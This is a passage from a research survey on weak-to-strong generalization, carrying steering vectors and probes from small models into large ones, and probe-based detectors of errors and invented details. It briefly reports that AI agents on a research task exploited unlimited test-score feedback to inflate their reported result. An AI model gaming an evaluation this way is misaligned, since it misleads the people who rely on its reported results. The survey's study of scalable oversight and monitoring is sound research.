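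The 2025 forum essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* doubts that this trend can continue. It compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences will learn a mostly corrected version of the book, but a strong enough student with enough data could learn to predict the typos too. The essay likens this to emulating an old games console, which takes a much more powerful machine than the console itself. On this view, OpenAI's largest students were too weak to imitate their supervisors well, and a much stronger one might succeed.

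A student can also imitate weak models more easily if its pretraining text already includes a lot of their writing, according to the essay. OpenAI has a related concern about human supervisors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so a person's mistakes could be easier to learn than a small model's. The experiment may therefore make the problem look easier than it is.

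The essay's remedy is to treat each weak label as limited evidence and cap the labels' combined influence, so that no number of labels could force the student to imitate the supervisor. The proposal is a sketch, with no experiments or rule for setting the cap.

### Transferring the concept without the mistakes

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat the supervisor's labels as clues to a hidden concept. They assume that a language model can answer in many modes, such as different personas, and that examples in the prompt affect which mode it uses:

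p(answer | question, examples) = Σₖ p(answer | question, k) · p(k | examples)

A weak supervisor uses the right mode, k, but gives poorer answers within it. The aim is to transfer its choice of k to the large model while keeping the large model's own answers.

In one illustration, the concept is talking like a pirate. The supervisor was Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter model. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in a pirate's voice but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on such answers taught it to talk like a pirate but damaged its abilities. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 listed "conduct" and "construct" when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct". Afterward, it responded in pirate speech that the user should come up with the rhymes, and gave none.

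Somerstep and colleagues' alternative has the large model rewrite the labels before training:

1. They put several of the supervisor's questions and answers into the prompt of the untuned large model.
2. They add another question from the training set, and the large model answers it.
3. They repeat this for the remaining questions and fine-tune the large model on its own new answers.

With pirate examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 answered the film question in a pirate's voice and correctly named Paul Newman. Bayes' rule explains why the wrong answers in the prompt did little harm. Suppose the odds that GPT-3.5 should talk like a pirate start at 1 to 999, and each example is 100 times as likely to come from a pirate as from an ordinary assistant. After three examples, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the pirate. An example that wrongly names John Wayne hardly changes these odds, because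 the two personas are about equally likely to make that mistake.

This also suggests a way around Wentworth's objection to comparing clusters. The large model's probabilities determine which of its concepts best fits the small model's examples, so nobody has to measure the overlap between the two models' concepts.

The method relies on the small model's mistakes not matching some other concept the large model has learned. If GPT-3.5 had also learned a persona of a pirate who is bad at film trivia, enough wrong answers would steer it towards that persona. In their proof, Somerstep and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur and that the large model can already produce the right answers.

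Somerstep and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on weak labels has limited benefits. They assume different kinds of mistakes from Lang and colleagues, which explains why the two results seem to contradict each other. Somerstep and colleagues assume the supervisor is off in a consistent direction that the student can represent perfectly, so the student inherits the error. In the restaurant example, the student couldn't separate the mislabelled reviews from their neighbours.

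Two other theoretical papers similarly distinguish what the student learns in pretraining from what the weak supervisor teaches it. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student has already learned a difficult general skill in pretraining, and the supervisor contributes only an easier, specialised one. Too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the difficult skill. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise assumes that the strong model knows the features each task needs from pretraining. These papers explain how weak labels could draw out knowledge the large model already has, but experiments are needed to establish whether it has that knowledge.

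### Choosing which labels to trust

It makes sense to train on the better of the small model's labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) define a *trust function* as anything that scores a weak label from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct, without access to the right answer. Their trust function is a small neural network that reads the supervisor's last-layer hidden state at the final token of its answer. They train it on questions with known answers, use it to score the supervisor's labels on different questions, and train the student only on the highest-scoring labels.

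The table shows some of their results, in percent correct. The last three columns use the same number of training examples.

| Task, supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge, OLMo 2, 1B and 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
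| Competition mathematics, Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo 2, 1B and 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On general knowledge, the trusted labels worked about as well as correct ones, and they made a large difference for OLMo. With the 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor, the trust function's AUROC was 92%, and 98% of the labels it selected were correct. The small model's hidden states therefore contained considerable information about which of its answers were correct. On mathematics, random weak labels worked nearly as well as correct ones, so there was little room for the filter to improve results.

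The Qwen3 chess student did better with trusted weak labels than with correct ones, mainly because the filter changed which puzzles the student saw. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but corrected the few wrong labels, the student scored 43.6%, well above the 39.9% it got from a random set of correctly labelled puzzles. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but difficulty doesn't explain this student's gain, since choosing puzzles at random with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%.

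Uzunoğlu and colleagues also built a chain of chess models in which each student supervised the next larger one. The final 14-billion-parameter model scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly. The chain also needed correctly labelled puzzles to train its trust functions.

The method's main limitation is that it needs correct answers to train the trust function. These can come from a different, easier set of questions, as they did for the mathematics competition, but the format has to stay the same. A trust function trained on multiple-choice questions worked poorly on chess.

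Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use a simpler signal and discard nothing. A small model learns from some human judgements which of two answers people prefer, and then labels the remaining pairs. If it gives its preferred answer a probability p of being the better one, that pair counts in the large model's training with a weight of

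weight = 2p − 1

A pair with p = 95% gets a weight of 0.9, and one with p = 55% gets 0.1. A coin flip gets zero.

The small models had 125 million and 500 million parameters, and the students had up to 7 billion. On a standard set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, a small model trained on 30% of the human labels produced a better student than all the human labels did. In a preliminary test, training on only the small model's most confident 30% of labels also beat training on human ones. People often disagree about which answer is better, and a small model that learns the general pattern may smooth out some of that noise. But the students were judged by how often another reward model scored their answers above those from before this training, and that reward model may well share biases with the small model that people don't have. Each result also comes from a single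 run.

Training only on confident labels helped much less with preferences in a project at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 500-million-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand, including this one, and the best reached a PGR of 23%. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 97% within five days.

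Several of the agents' methods compare the weak labels with the large model's representation. One, with a PGR of 75%, favours examples whose neighbours in that representation have the same weak label, which applies the argument by Lang and colleagues almost directly. Another, with a PGR of 93%, searches the large model's hidden states for a direction that gives consistent answers, without using correct labels, and puts more weight on examples where those answers match the weak labels.

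The 97% is probably too high. The agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions and see each set's score on the test data, and some of them exploited this. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but a second one failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues applied another of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

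Selecting confident or trusted labels tends to keep the clear cases. These are enough to identify the concept but not to draw its boundary, so the large model has to work out the difficult cases itself. In Wentworth's problem, this would mean training GPT only on stories from the middle of the ellipse. But if the clearest detective stories all involve a murder, the selected labels fit "murder mystery" just as well, and selection has removed the stories about stolen necklaces that could distinguish the two.

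### Did the large model already know the answers?

A sceptic could say that these students learn very little from their supervisors. The large models have read an enormous amount of human writing, including exam questions and discussions of which answers are good, so the weak labels may only tell them what kind of output to give. OpenAI raised this objection itself, and thought questions like those in one of its science tests were very likely in the pretraining data in some form. On many of the tasks, prompting its largest models with five correctly answered examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them.

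A high PGR is hard to interpret without knowing how well the student did before training, as the OLMo results on general knowledge show. The student trained on random weak labels scored 74.7%, closing 31.6 of the 38.1 points between the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels, for a PGR of 83%. But the same model scored 73.8% before it had seen any labels, which is already a PGR of 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. By their measure, random weak labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement and trusted labels recovered 96%.

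Some evidence suggests that a student can outperform its teacher without having seen the answers in pretraining. OpenAI had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for newer models that had learned from images alone, without category names. The students did considerably better than AlexNet. They can't have memorised the labels, though pretraining had given them a good representation of what the pictures showed. Wen and colleagues designed tests that couldn't be solved with memorised pretraining data alone, and most earlier methods had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of only about 20% on them.

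Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied when during pretraining a model becomes able to outperform its weak supervisor. They took 154 saved versions of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another, from the beginning of pretraining to the end, and trained each on preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. The earliest versions failed to beat the supervisor, but later ones did, after which accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. A version's success tracked how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from its hidden states, which was a better predictor than how well the version predicted text in general.

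The last finding is less surprising than it sounds, because Yao and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of each frozen model, and a linear layer can't learn a concept that isn't linearly readable. The dependence on pretraining is still informative, and it partly supports the objection. Weak labels seem to work by drawing on something the student has already learned, but the student can have a good representation of the concept without having learned the answers.

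This does no harm in Wentworth's problem, which assumes that GPT already has a better notion of detective stories than the topic model. It is more serious for supervising systems that surpass human experts, because human writing contains no examples of judgements beyond human ability. The 2025 essay argues that the method should reach, at most, roughly the best performance found in the pretraining data.

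### True or merely believed

Truth is hard to identify from rough labels because other concepts, such as popular belief, overlap closely with it. Suppose a small model labels 1,000 statements as true or false to teach a large model to recognise true ones. Popular belief is right about 900 of the statements and wrong about the other 100. The small model labels 810 of the 900 correctly, but its labels match popular belief on 70 of the other 100. In total, its labels match the truth for 840 statements and popular belief for 880, so they identify the wrong concept despite being 84% accurate. If the labels matched popular belief on only 40 of those 100 statements, the totals would be 870 for truth and 850 for belief, and the same method could teach the right concept.

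Choosing confident labels may not help, since small models can assign high confidence to popular misconceptions. Llama 2's confidence was nearly useless for predicting GPT-4's errors on TruthfulQA. The confidence loss relies on the large model's own predictions, which may contain the same misconceptions.

Correct labels help most on the disputed statements. A student that has learned what is true will get most of them right, and one that has learned what people believe will get most of them wrong, so 20 such statements should be enough to tell which it has learned. But someone has to know the 20 answers, which is easy for facts like the capital of Kazakhstan and much harder in a field where the experts may share the misconception.

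## Carrying a steering direction from a small model into a large one

A small model's labels show which texts it puts in a category, but not how it represents that category. A *steering vector* taken from the small model can pass on the concept more directly. It is a direction added to a model's hidden states during generation to make some quality more likely in the text. Researchers have to translate a small model's vector before using it in a large model, because the large model's hidden states have more dimensions and arrange information differently.

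### Making the vector and the map

To make a vector for cheerfulness, researchers run cheerful and gloomy prompts through the small model, record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average state for cheerful prompts − average state for gloomy prompts

To steer that same model, software replaces each hidden state h at the chosen layer with

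h + α · v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and α sets the strength.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that if two models share a tokeniser and training data, an *affine* map relates their hidden states. Such a map multiplies by a fixed matrix A and adds a fixed offset p:

large model's state ≈ A · small model's state + p

Their reasoning is that both models learn the same underlying features of language from the same text, and that each then squeezes those features into its own limited space. If this is right, researchers can carry a vector across as follows:

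1. They compute v in the small model.
2. They run the same ordinary text through both models and record the hidden states, at layers of similar relative depth.
3. They find the A and p that bring the mapped small states as close as possible to the large ones.
4. They multiply v by A and add the result to the large model's hidden states.

Only the first step needs examples of cheerfulness. The map is a general translation, so it can carry vectors for other qualities too.

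Suppose the small model's hidden states have two numbers, a and b, the large model's have three, and the fitted map turns (a, b) into (2a + 1, a + b, 3b − 1).

| | Small model | Mapped into the large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average for cheerful prompts | (3, 1) | (7, 4, 2) |
| Average for gloomy prompts | (1, 2) | (3, 3, 5) |
| Difference | (2, −1) | (4, 1, −3) |

Subtracting one average from the other cancels the offset (1, 0, −1), so the mapped vector should not include it. Bello and colleagues' formula adds it, which would give (5, 1, −4) here, but other researchers leave it out.

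Mapped vectors cannot point in every direction in the large model, because they all have the form (2a, a + b, 3b) and so lie in one plane. If the large model separates sincere cheerfulness from sarcasm along (3, −6, 2), which is perpendicular to that plane, no vector from the small model can steer it along that direction. In Google's Gemma 2 family, hidden states have 2,304 numbers in the 2-billion-parameter model and 3,584 in the 9-billion-parameter one, which leaves at least 1,280 dimensions that vectors mapped from the smaller model cannot reach.

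A map also can't add a distinction the small model doesn't make. If the small model's average state is the same for sincere and sarcastic prompts, the difference between the two averages is zero, and multiplying it by any matrix still gives zero.

### Between two sizes of Gemma

Bello and colleagues fitted a map from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one on ten million tokens of general text. When they used the map to carry over a steering vector for dogs, the larger model continued a passage with "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!" Without steering, it had continued the passage with text about a new religion.

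For a more systematic test, they used 13 sets of two-choice questions, such as whether the model would say that it could reach its goals better by being secretive. They measured the difference between the logits of the two choices under the carried vector, and compared it with the difference under a vector made in the larger model itself. The average correlation across questions ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the set.

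These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the same model answers the same questions in both conditions. The results would correlate to some extent even if the carried vector did nothing, and perfectly if neither vector did anything. Bello and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector. They also say it is not yet known how large the size gap between the models can be, for example whether a 100-million-parameter model can steer a 70-billion-parameter one.

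Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested such maps more harshly. In *model stitching*, text passes through the first layers of one model, a map translates the hidden states, and the other model's remaining layers produce the prediction. The score is the average of −ln(probability) for the actual next token, so lower is better. The larger Gemma scored 2.36 alone and the smaller one 2.52, but the smaller one's early layers stitched to the larger one's later layers scored 3.28. In two other pairs of models, the stitched version also failed to beat the smaller model. Part of the worsening must come from errors in the map, but the results fit the idea that the later layers can't recover what the small model didn't compute.

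The stitched maps did better at carrying single directions. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on a 70-million-parameter model, then mapped a 160-million-parameter model's states into the smaller model's space and applied the probe to them. It was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. They also mapped steering vectors for the language of a response from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one. The table shows how often the steered model answered English prompts in the intended language.

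| Language | Small model, own vector | Large model, own vector | Large model, carried vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |

The Greek vector worked in the small model but almost completely failed when carried into the large one, so the problem was in the map. Chen and colleagues had fitted the map on web text, and languages more common in such text generally transferred better. A map fitted on text with hardly any Greek is unlikely to get the Greek direction right. For French, the carried vector worked far better than the large model's own, so a large model's own vector isn't always the best available.

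Carried vectors did much worse with instructions about the form of a response. Chen and colleagues suspect that the markers separating turns in a chat caused this, because those markers don't occur in the web text used for the map.

They also broke the hidden states down into thousands of features and checked which ones the mapping preserved. Features tied to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning mostly transferred either well or badly. This fits their suggestion that a larger model uses much of its extra capacity to represent increasingly specific meanings.

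### Why a probe needs a different map

A probe is a list of weights w that turns a hidden state h into a score, w · h. In the example with two and three numbers, suppose a tracks tone and b tracks the length of the text. The vector is (2, −1) because the gloomy prompts happened to be longer. A probe for tone alone is (1, 0).

Using this probe in the large model requires the map from large to small. Here a = (x − 1)/2, where x is the first of the large model's three numbers, so the carried probe is (½, 0, 0), apart from a constant that shifts every score equally. Its score still doesn't depend on length, because one more unit of b changes the large state by (0, 1, 3), which leaves x unchanged. Mapping the probe forward like a steering vector would give (2, 1, 0), whose tone score would wrongly rise with every unit of b.

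In general, if the reverse map has matrix M and offset c, then

w · small state ≈ w · (M · large state + c) = (Mᵀw) · large state + constant

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. So a steering vector goes forward through A, and a probe goes through Mᵀ. Chen and colleagues had used both rules, but on different pairs of models, so their results couldn't show which kind of direction transfers better.

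Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made that comparison in November with three models of similar size from different families: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They began with each model separately, because a good probe and a good steering vector can differ even there. A good probe discounts whatever varies for unrelated reasons, as (1, 0) ignores length. They moved step by step from such a probe to the plain difference of averages, d, using the direction

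(Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

Σ describes how the hidden states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, and a very large λ returns d. They compared all directions at strengths that produced the same small KL divergence on unrelated sentences, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more.

The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 96% to 98%, compared with 60% to 89% for d. But the directions that steered best were closer to d. When used as a steering vector, the best truthfulness probe shifted the models towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as d did. The best sentiment probe steered about as well as d, though a direction between the two steered better than either. In Gemma, d steered well even though it was barely better than guessing as a truthfulness probe.

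Sadeghi and Becker then carried directions between all six ordered pairs of models, using maps fitted on neutral Wikipedia sentences. The table shows how much of the receiving model's own result the carried direction kept. The direction in the last row separates questions a model can answer from questions it can't.

| Concept | Probe's AUROC above chance | Steering vector's effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
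| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| "Unknown" | 89–96% | 30–79% |

Probes and steering vectors transferred poorly when sent through each other's map. Probes sent into Gemma through the forward map kept at most 17% of their AUROC above chance. Gemma's truthfulness vector pushed the other two models slightly away from the truth when sent through the map for probes, whereas the forward map preserved 62% to 69% of its effect.

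The finding that probes transfer better than vectors is less certain. Under the rules Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the twelve pairings for truthfulness and sentiment were inconclusive. The two columns also measure different things, and an AUROC near 100% can hide a real loss. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% and beat the vectors in nine pairings instead of eleven. The maps also fitted the test texts much less well than the neutral sentences, which may have caused some of the vectors' losses.

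### From 1.7 billion parameters to 235 billion

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, published the same month, tested a much bigger gap in size. The aim was to make models that write out their reasoning spend less time rechecking it. The vector came from Qwen3-1.7B with the help of a *natural language autoencoder*, a pair of models of which one describes a hidden state in words and the other rebuilds the hidden state from the description. Vitenko made the vector in these steps:

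1. In one correct solution to a competition problem, find the 35 paragraph breaks after which the small model began to doubt itself, with words such as "Wait" or "But".
2. Have the first model describe the hidden state at each break. The description ends with a prediction of the text to come.
3. Replace that prediction with one in which the solution simply continues.
4. Have the second model turn the original and the edited description into hidden states, and subtract the first from the second.
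5. Scale the 35 differences to equal length and average them.

During generation, the method adds the vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. For each larger Qwen3 model, Vitenko fitted an affine map on about 46,700 pairs of hidden states and tuned the steering strength on separate questions. The tests used 400 problems from MATH and 128 harder competition problems. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

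| Model | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Tokens saved, hard problems | Accuracy change, hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B (source) | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The largest model has almost 140 times as many parameters as the source, although it uses only 22 billion of them for each token. This result partly answers the question about size that Bello and colleagues left open, at least within one family and for one behaviour. The small accuracy losses on MATH are weak evidence about how steering affects the larger models' reasoning, because those models solved about 98% or more of the problems without steering, so few problems were hard enough for them to show damage.

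Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers 3% to 7% longer, so the maps alone don't explain the savings. The carried vector saved 31.9% of tokens, more than the 26.7% saved by a vector that Vitenko built inside the 8B model by subtracting its average state before a "Wait" paragraph from its average state before an ordinary one. But Vitenko made those two vectors by different methods. A vector made by subtracting averages in the 1.7B model and carried to the 8B model saved 22.0%, about four fifths as much as the one made the same way inside the 8B model.

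The small model's descriptions transferred much less well. Vitenko mapped hidden states from the 8B and 30B models down to the small model's space, had the autoencoder describe and rebuild them, and mapped the result back up. This preserved 33% and 39% of their variation, compared with 63% for the small model's own states. Mapping down and up without the description preserved 58% and 69%, so putting the states into words lost a further 25 and 30 percentage points.

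The descriptions also contained little information specific to the larger model. Vitenko looked at about 964 paragraph breaks where the two models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start expressing doubt. If the descriptions captured that difference, doubt should have come up more in the description of the model more likely to express it. The correlation was only 0.07 to 0.19, depending on the model and on how Vitenko scored doubt. A description of the small model's state on the same text also worked almost as well for reconstructing the large model's state as a description of the large model's own state. The descriptions therefore mostly captured the text that both models had read.

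The success of a steering vector carried from a small model into a large one is only weak evidence that the small model's descriptions can be used to monitor the large one. Steering requires only one correct direction, while a description has to capture the whole state, including whatever the large model computes and the small one doesn't.

### Does a working vector mean a shared concept?

A vector from one model can steer another for reasons other than a shared concept, so successful steering doesn't prove that the models share one.

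A model may change its behavior when steered in almost any direction. Sadeghi and Becker found that even random directions made the models decline more of the questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. A vector carried over from a small model therefore has to do better than a random one, as Vitenko's did at shortening answers.

A vector can also work without matching the large model's own direction. The usual measure of a match is the *cosine*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, but achieved 72% and 70% of its effect. This is probably because Gemma's own vector, a difference of averages, consists mostly of variation unrelated to sentiment. The carried vectors lacked that variation but matched other directions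 in Gemma that better separated positive from negative reviews. So the models may share the concept here, but the steering effect alone isn't enough to tell.

In the other ten pairings, the cosines were between 0.53 and 0.81, higher than with shuffled labels. This agreement is better evidence of a shared direction than successful steering, because it compares two vectors that the researchers made separately. Vitenko's version of this check gave cosines of 0.95 and 0.96 in the 30B and 8B models, but the large model's vector had passed through the maps and the small model's autoencoder, so the agreement isn't independent.

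Even a vector that matches well may leave out distinctions that matter. Some of a reasoning model's checks catch real mistakes, though in the 1.7B model only 1.8% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. When Vitenko built one vector from useful checks and another from redundant ones, the two were almost identical, with a cosine of at least 0.98. The carried vector therefore discourages both kinds, which may be why accuracy on hard problems fell at every size. A larger model may well have a better sense of which checks it needs, but the vector makes no use of it. (Carrying isn't the only culprit, since vectors built inside the 8B and 30B models also seemed to cost some accuracy on hard problems.)

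A probe on the small model's hidden states could partly tell useful checks from redundant ones, with an AUROC of 75%, so the hidden states encoded some of the distinction but the steering vector didn't capture it. If a small model doesn't encode a distinction at all, a better map between the models won't help. For instance, if it doesn't separate detective stories from police memoirs, its vector will push a larger model towards both.

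### Limits across model families

Most of the evidence comes from pairs of models in the same family, with the same tokeniser and similar training data, and the hypothesis covers only such pairs. Sadeghi and Becker worked across families by comparing hidden states only at the end of each text, so the tokenisers didn't have to match. But their models all had between 8 and 12 billion parameters, so their results don't show what happens when a vector is moved between models that differ in family and also differ greatly in size.

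Affine maps don't always work, even under favourable conditions. Bello and colleagues note that a group led by Narmeen Oozeer got mixed or negative results with them and mainly used a nonlinear map instead. Oozeer's group fitted its maps on the data it had used to produce the steering vectors, rather than on general text. This might explain part of the difference.

It is also possible to fit a map without running any text through the models. A language model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary and compares the final hidden state with each one to compute the logits. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) take these vectors for 100,000 tokens that both models share and fit a linear map from one set to the other. This should work best if the tokens have similar positions relative to one another in both models. They mostly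 do in different sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 3, but much less so in Gemma 2. Maps between hidden states did carry several steering vectors from one size of Gemma 2 to another, so the token vectors don't capture everything two models have in common.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

A steering vector is the same for every question, so it can't supply "Astana" for one question and "Canberra" for the next. At most, it can make a model favour true answers the model already represents, or admit more readily that it doesn't know. The truthfulness vectors in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment had the first effect, but only on TruthfulQA, the question set they were made from.

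To test whether a vector could make models admit ignorance, Sadeghi and Becker asked them 4,000 trivia questions. For each question, they recorded the model's most likely answer and sampled five more. They left out questions where any of the six answers was right. They called the most likely answer *confident* if at least four of the five samples repeated it and *uncertain* if at most two did. They then steered each model with its own vector for "unknown".

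| Change after steering, in percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain errors that became "I don't know" | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors that became "I don't know" | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers that became "I don't know" | +7 | +3 | +1 |

A vector carried from another model achieved between 30% and 79% of the gain on uncertain errors. At this strength, neither a carried vector nor the model's own did much against confident falsehoods. At the highest strength, Llama's own vector made it decline an additional 40% of the questions it had got confidently wrong, but also 33% of those it had got right.

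## Small detectors that read the large model's internal state

A steering vector is the same for every question, but the generator's hidden state differs from one question to the next, so reading it can reveal more about a particular answer. A probe turns a hidden state h into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training adjusts only the weights w and the offset b. If h is (2, −1), w is (0.5, −1) and b is −1, then w · h + b is 1 and the score is 73%. A probe trained on answers labelled right or wrong estimates the chance that a new answer is correct.

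Each hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe on it has 4,097 parameters, about a two-millionth of the model's count. A classifier of that size working directly from the text could do little more than count words. The probe can be so small because Llama has already processed the text, as GPT-2 had for the sentiment classifier of 2019.

A small model that reads only the text needs some knowledge of Kazakhstan to flag the claim that Almaty is the capital. A probe can flag it without that knowledge, provided that the generator's hidden states differ consistently between recalled facts and guesses.

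### Training a correctness probe

To train a correctness probe, researchers fit a small classifier to predict whether the generator's answers are right or wrong, using labelled answers and the generator's hidden states at chosen layers and tokens. Zhu, Yang and colleagues trained their question-only probes in much the same way, but used a smaller model's embedding of the question as input. Researchers test a correctness probe on new questions, and preferably on new kinds of question.

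Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, used this recipe to build LiLaVe, a verifier for mathematics. For each set of problems, they trained it on about 5,000 answers to 1,000 questions. It scores 80 hidden states per answer, from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens, and averages the results. Instead of the linear formula, it uses a collection of decision trees, which did better in their tests. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) found small neural networks better than linear probes, but *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found no clear advantage for complex methods.

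The table compares LiLaVe's AUROC on answers from Llama 3.1 8B with that of other methods. The two full-size verifiers are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on more than 250,000 examples.

| Problems | LiLaVe | Generator's stated confidence | Generator's token probabilities | First full-size verifier | Second full-size verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School problems (GSM8K) | 86% | 68% | 78% | 81% | 88% |
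| Harder school problems | 78% | 60% | 63% | 73% | 75% |
| Linear equations | 93% | 61% | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 88% | 79% | 67% | 79% | 90% |

LiLaVe performed about as well as full-size verifiers trained on far more data. But it had the advantage of learning from the generator's own answers, while the full-size verifiers learned from other models' solutions.

LiLaVe scored 1,319 answers in 3.4 seconds on a laptop, using hidden states that had already been saved. A full-size verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. Piotrowski and colleagues put the overall speed-up for generation and checking together at no more than a factor of two, because the generator still has to write the answers.

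In best-of-N, choosing the answer with the highest LiLaVe score was less accurate than a plain majority vote once there were many samples. Weighting each vote by its LiLaVe score worked best. The scores were also useful for deciding when to ask for a correction. Telling Llama that its answer was wrong, even when it was right, lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points because the model changed many right answers to wrong ones. Asking for corrections only on low-scoring answers raised accuracy, clearly on two sets of problems and slightly on the other two.

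LiLaVe transferred unevenly between kinds of problem. After training on school problems, it had an AUROC of 87% on linear equations and 84% on competition problems. After training on competition problems, its AUROC was 72% on school problems and only 53% on linear equations, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Going back when an error appears

A probe can run while the generator is still generating text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *DSVD* that errors are easier to detect just after they happen than before. On a set of science questions, a probe that read the hidden states before the answer had an AUROC of 65%, and one that also read the answer had 87%. On trivia questions, the figures were 68% and 76%.

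Their method, Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding, therefore lets the generator make a mistake and then goes back:

1. The generator writes as usual, while small networks attached to its layers score each token for the chance that it is an error.
2. If any of the last ten tokens scores above 50%, the software deletes all ten.
3. The generator proposes five new continuations of 20 tokens each.
4. The software keeps the one with the best combination of high probability and low error scores, and writing resumes.

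In their illustration, the model writes that Fullers Bridge is in New Zealand, goes back, and writes Australia instead.

Training the networks requires labels for individual tokens. For each wrong answer in the training data, Guo and colleagues found the point where the model had been most likely to give the right answer instead and marked the token there as the error. They labelled the earlier tokens as correct and ignored the later ones.

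With Llama 2 7B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 36.9% to 56.3%, and the answers stayed about as informative. Among newer models, Llama 3 8B rose only from 61.8% to 64.5%, and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 86.3% to 85.8%. Factual precision scores for short biographies rose by 0.7 to 2.5 points. Going back to try again helps only if the generator is reasonably likely to produce the right answer on the second attempt, which may be why most of these gains are small.

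Guo and colleagues also replaced the probes with a simple rule that went back whenever the second most likely token was at least 70% as likely as the first. This made Llama 2's answers much less informative and lowered their combined score for truth and informativeness below that of the unaided model. In the Kazakhstan example, the rule wouldn't trigger, because Astana is only 61% as likely as Almaty (0.36/0.59). The method adds only about 5% to the time per token when nothing triggers it and about 20% when it goes back ten times in an answer.

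### Invented names in long answers

A long answer can mix dozens of true details with a few invented ones, so a single score for the whole text isn't much use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate the chance that each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet check the names, dates and citations in thousands of long answers by searching the web. An item's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002".

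The table gives the AUROC for answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The first column of figures shows the best of three measures of the generator's uncertainty, one of which compares the meanings of several sampled answers. The last column is for probes with *adapters*, small sets of trained parameters added to the generator's layers.

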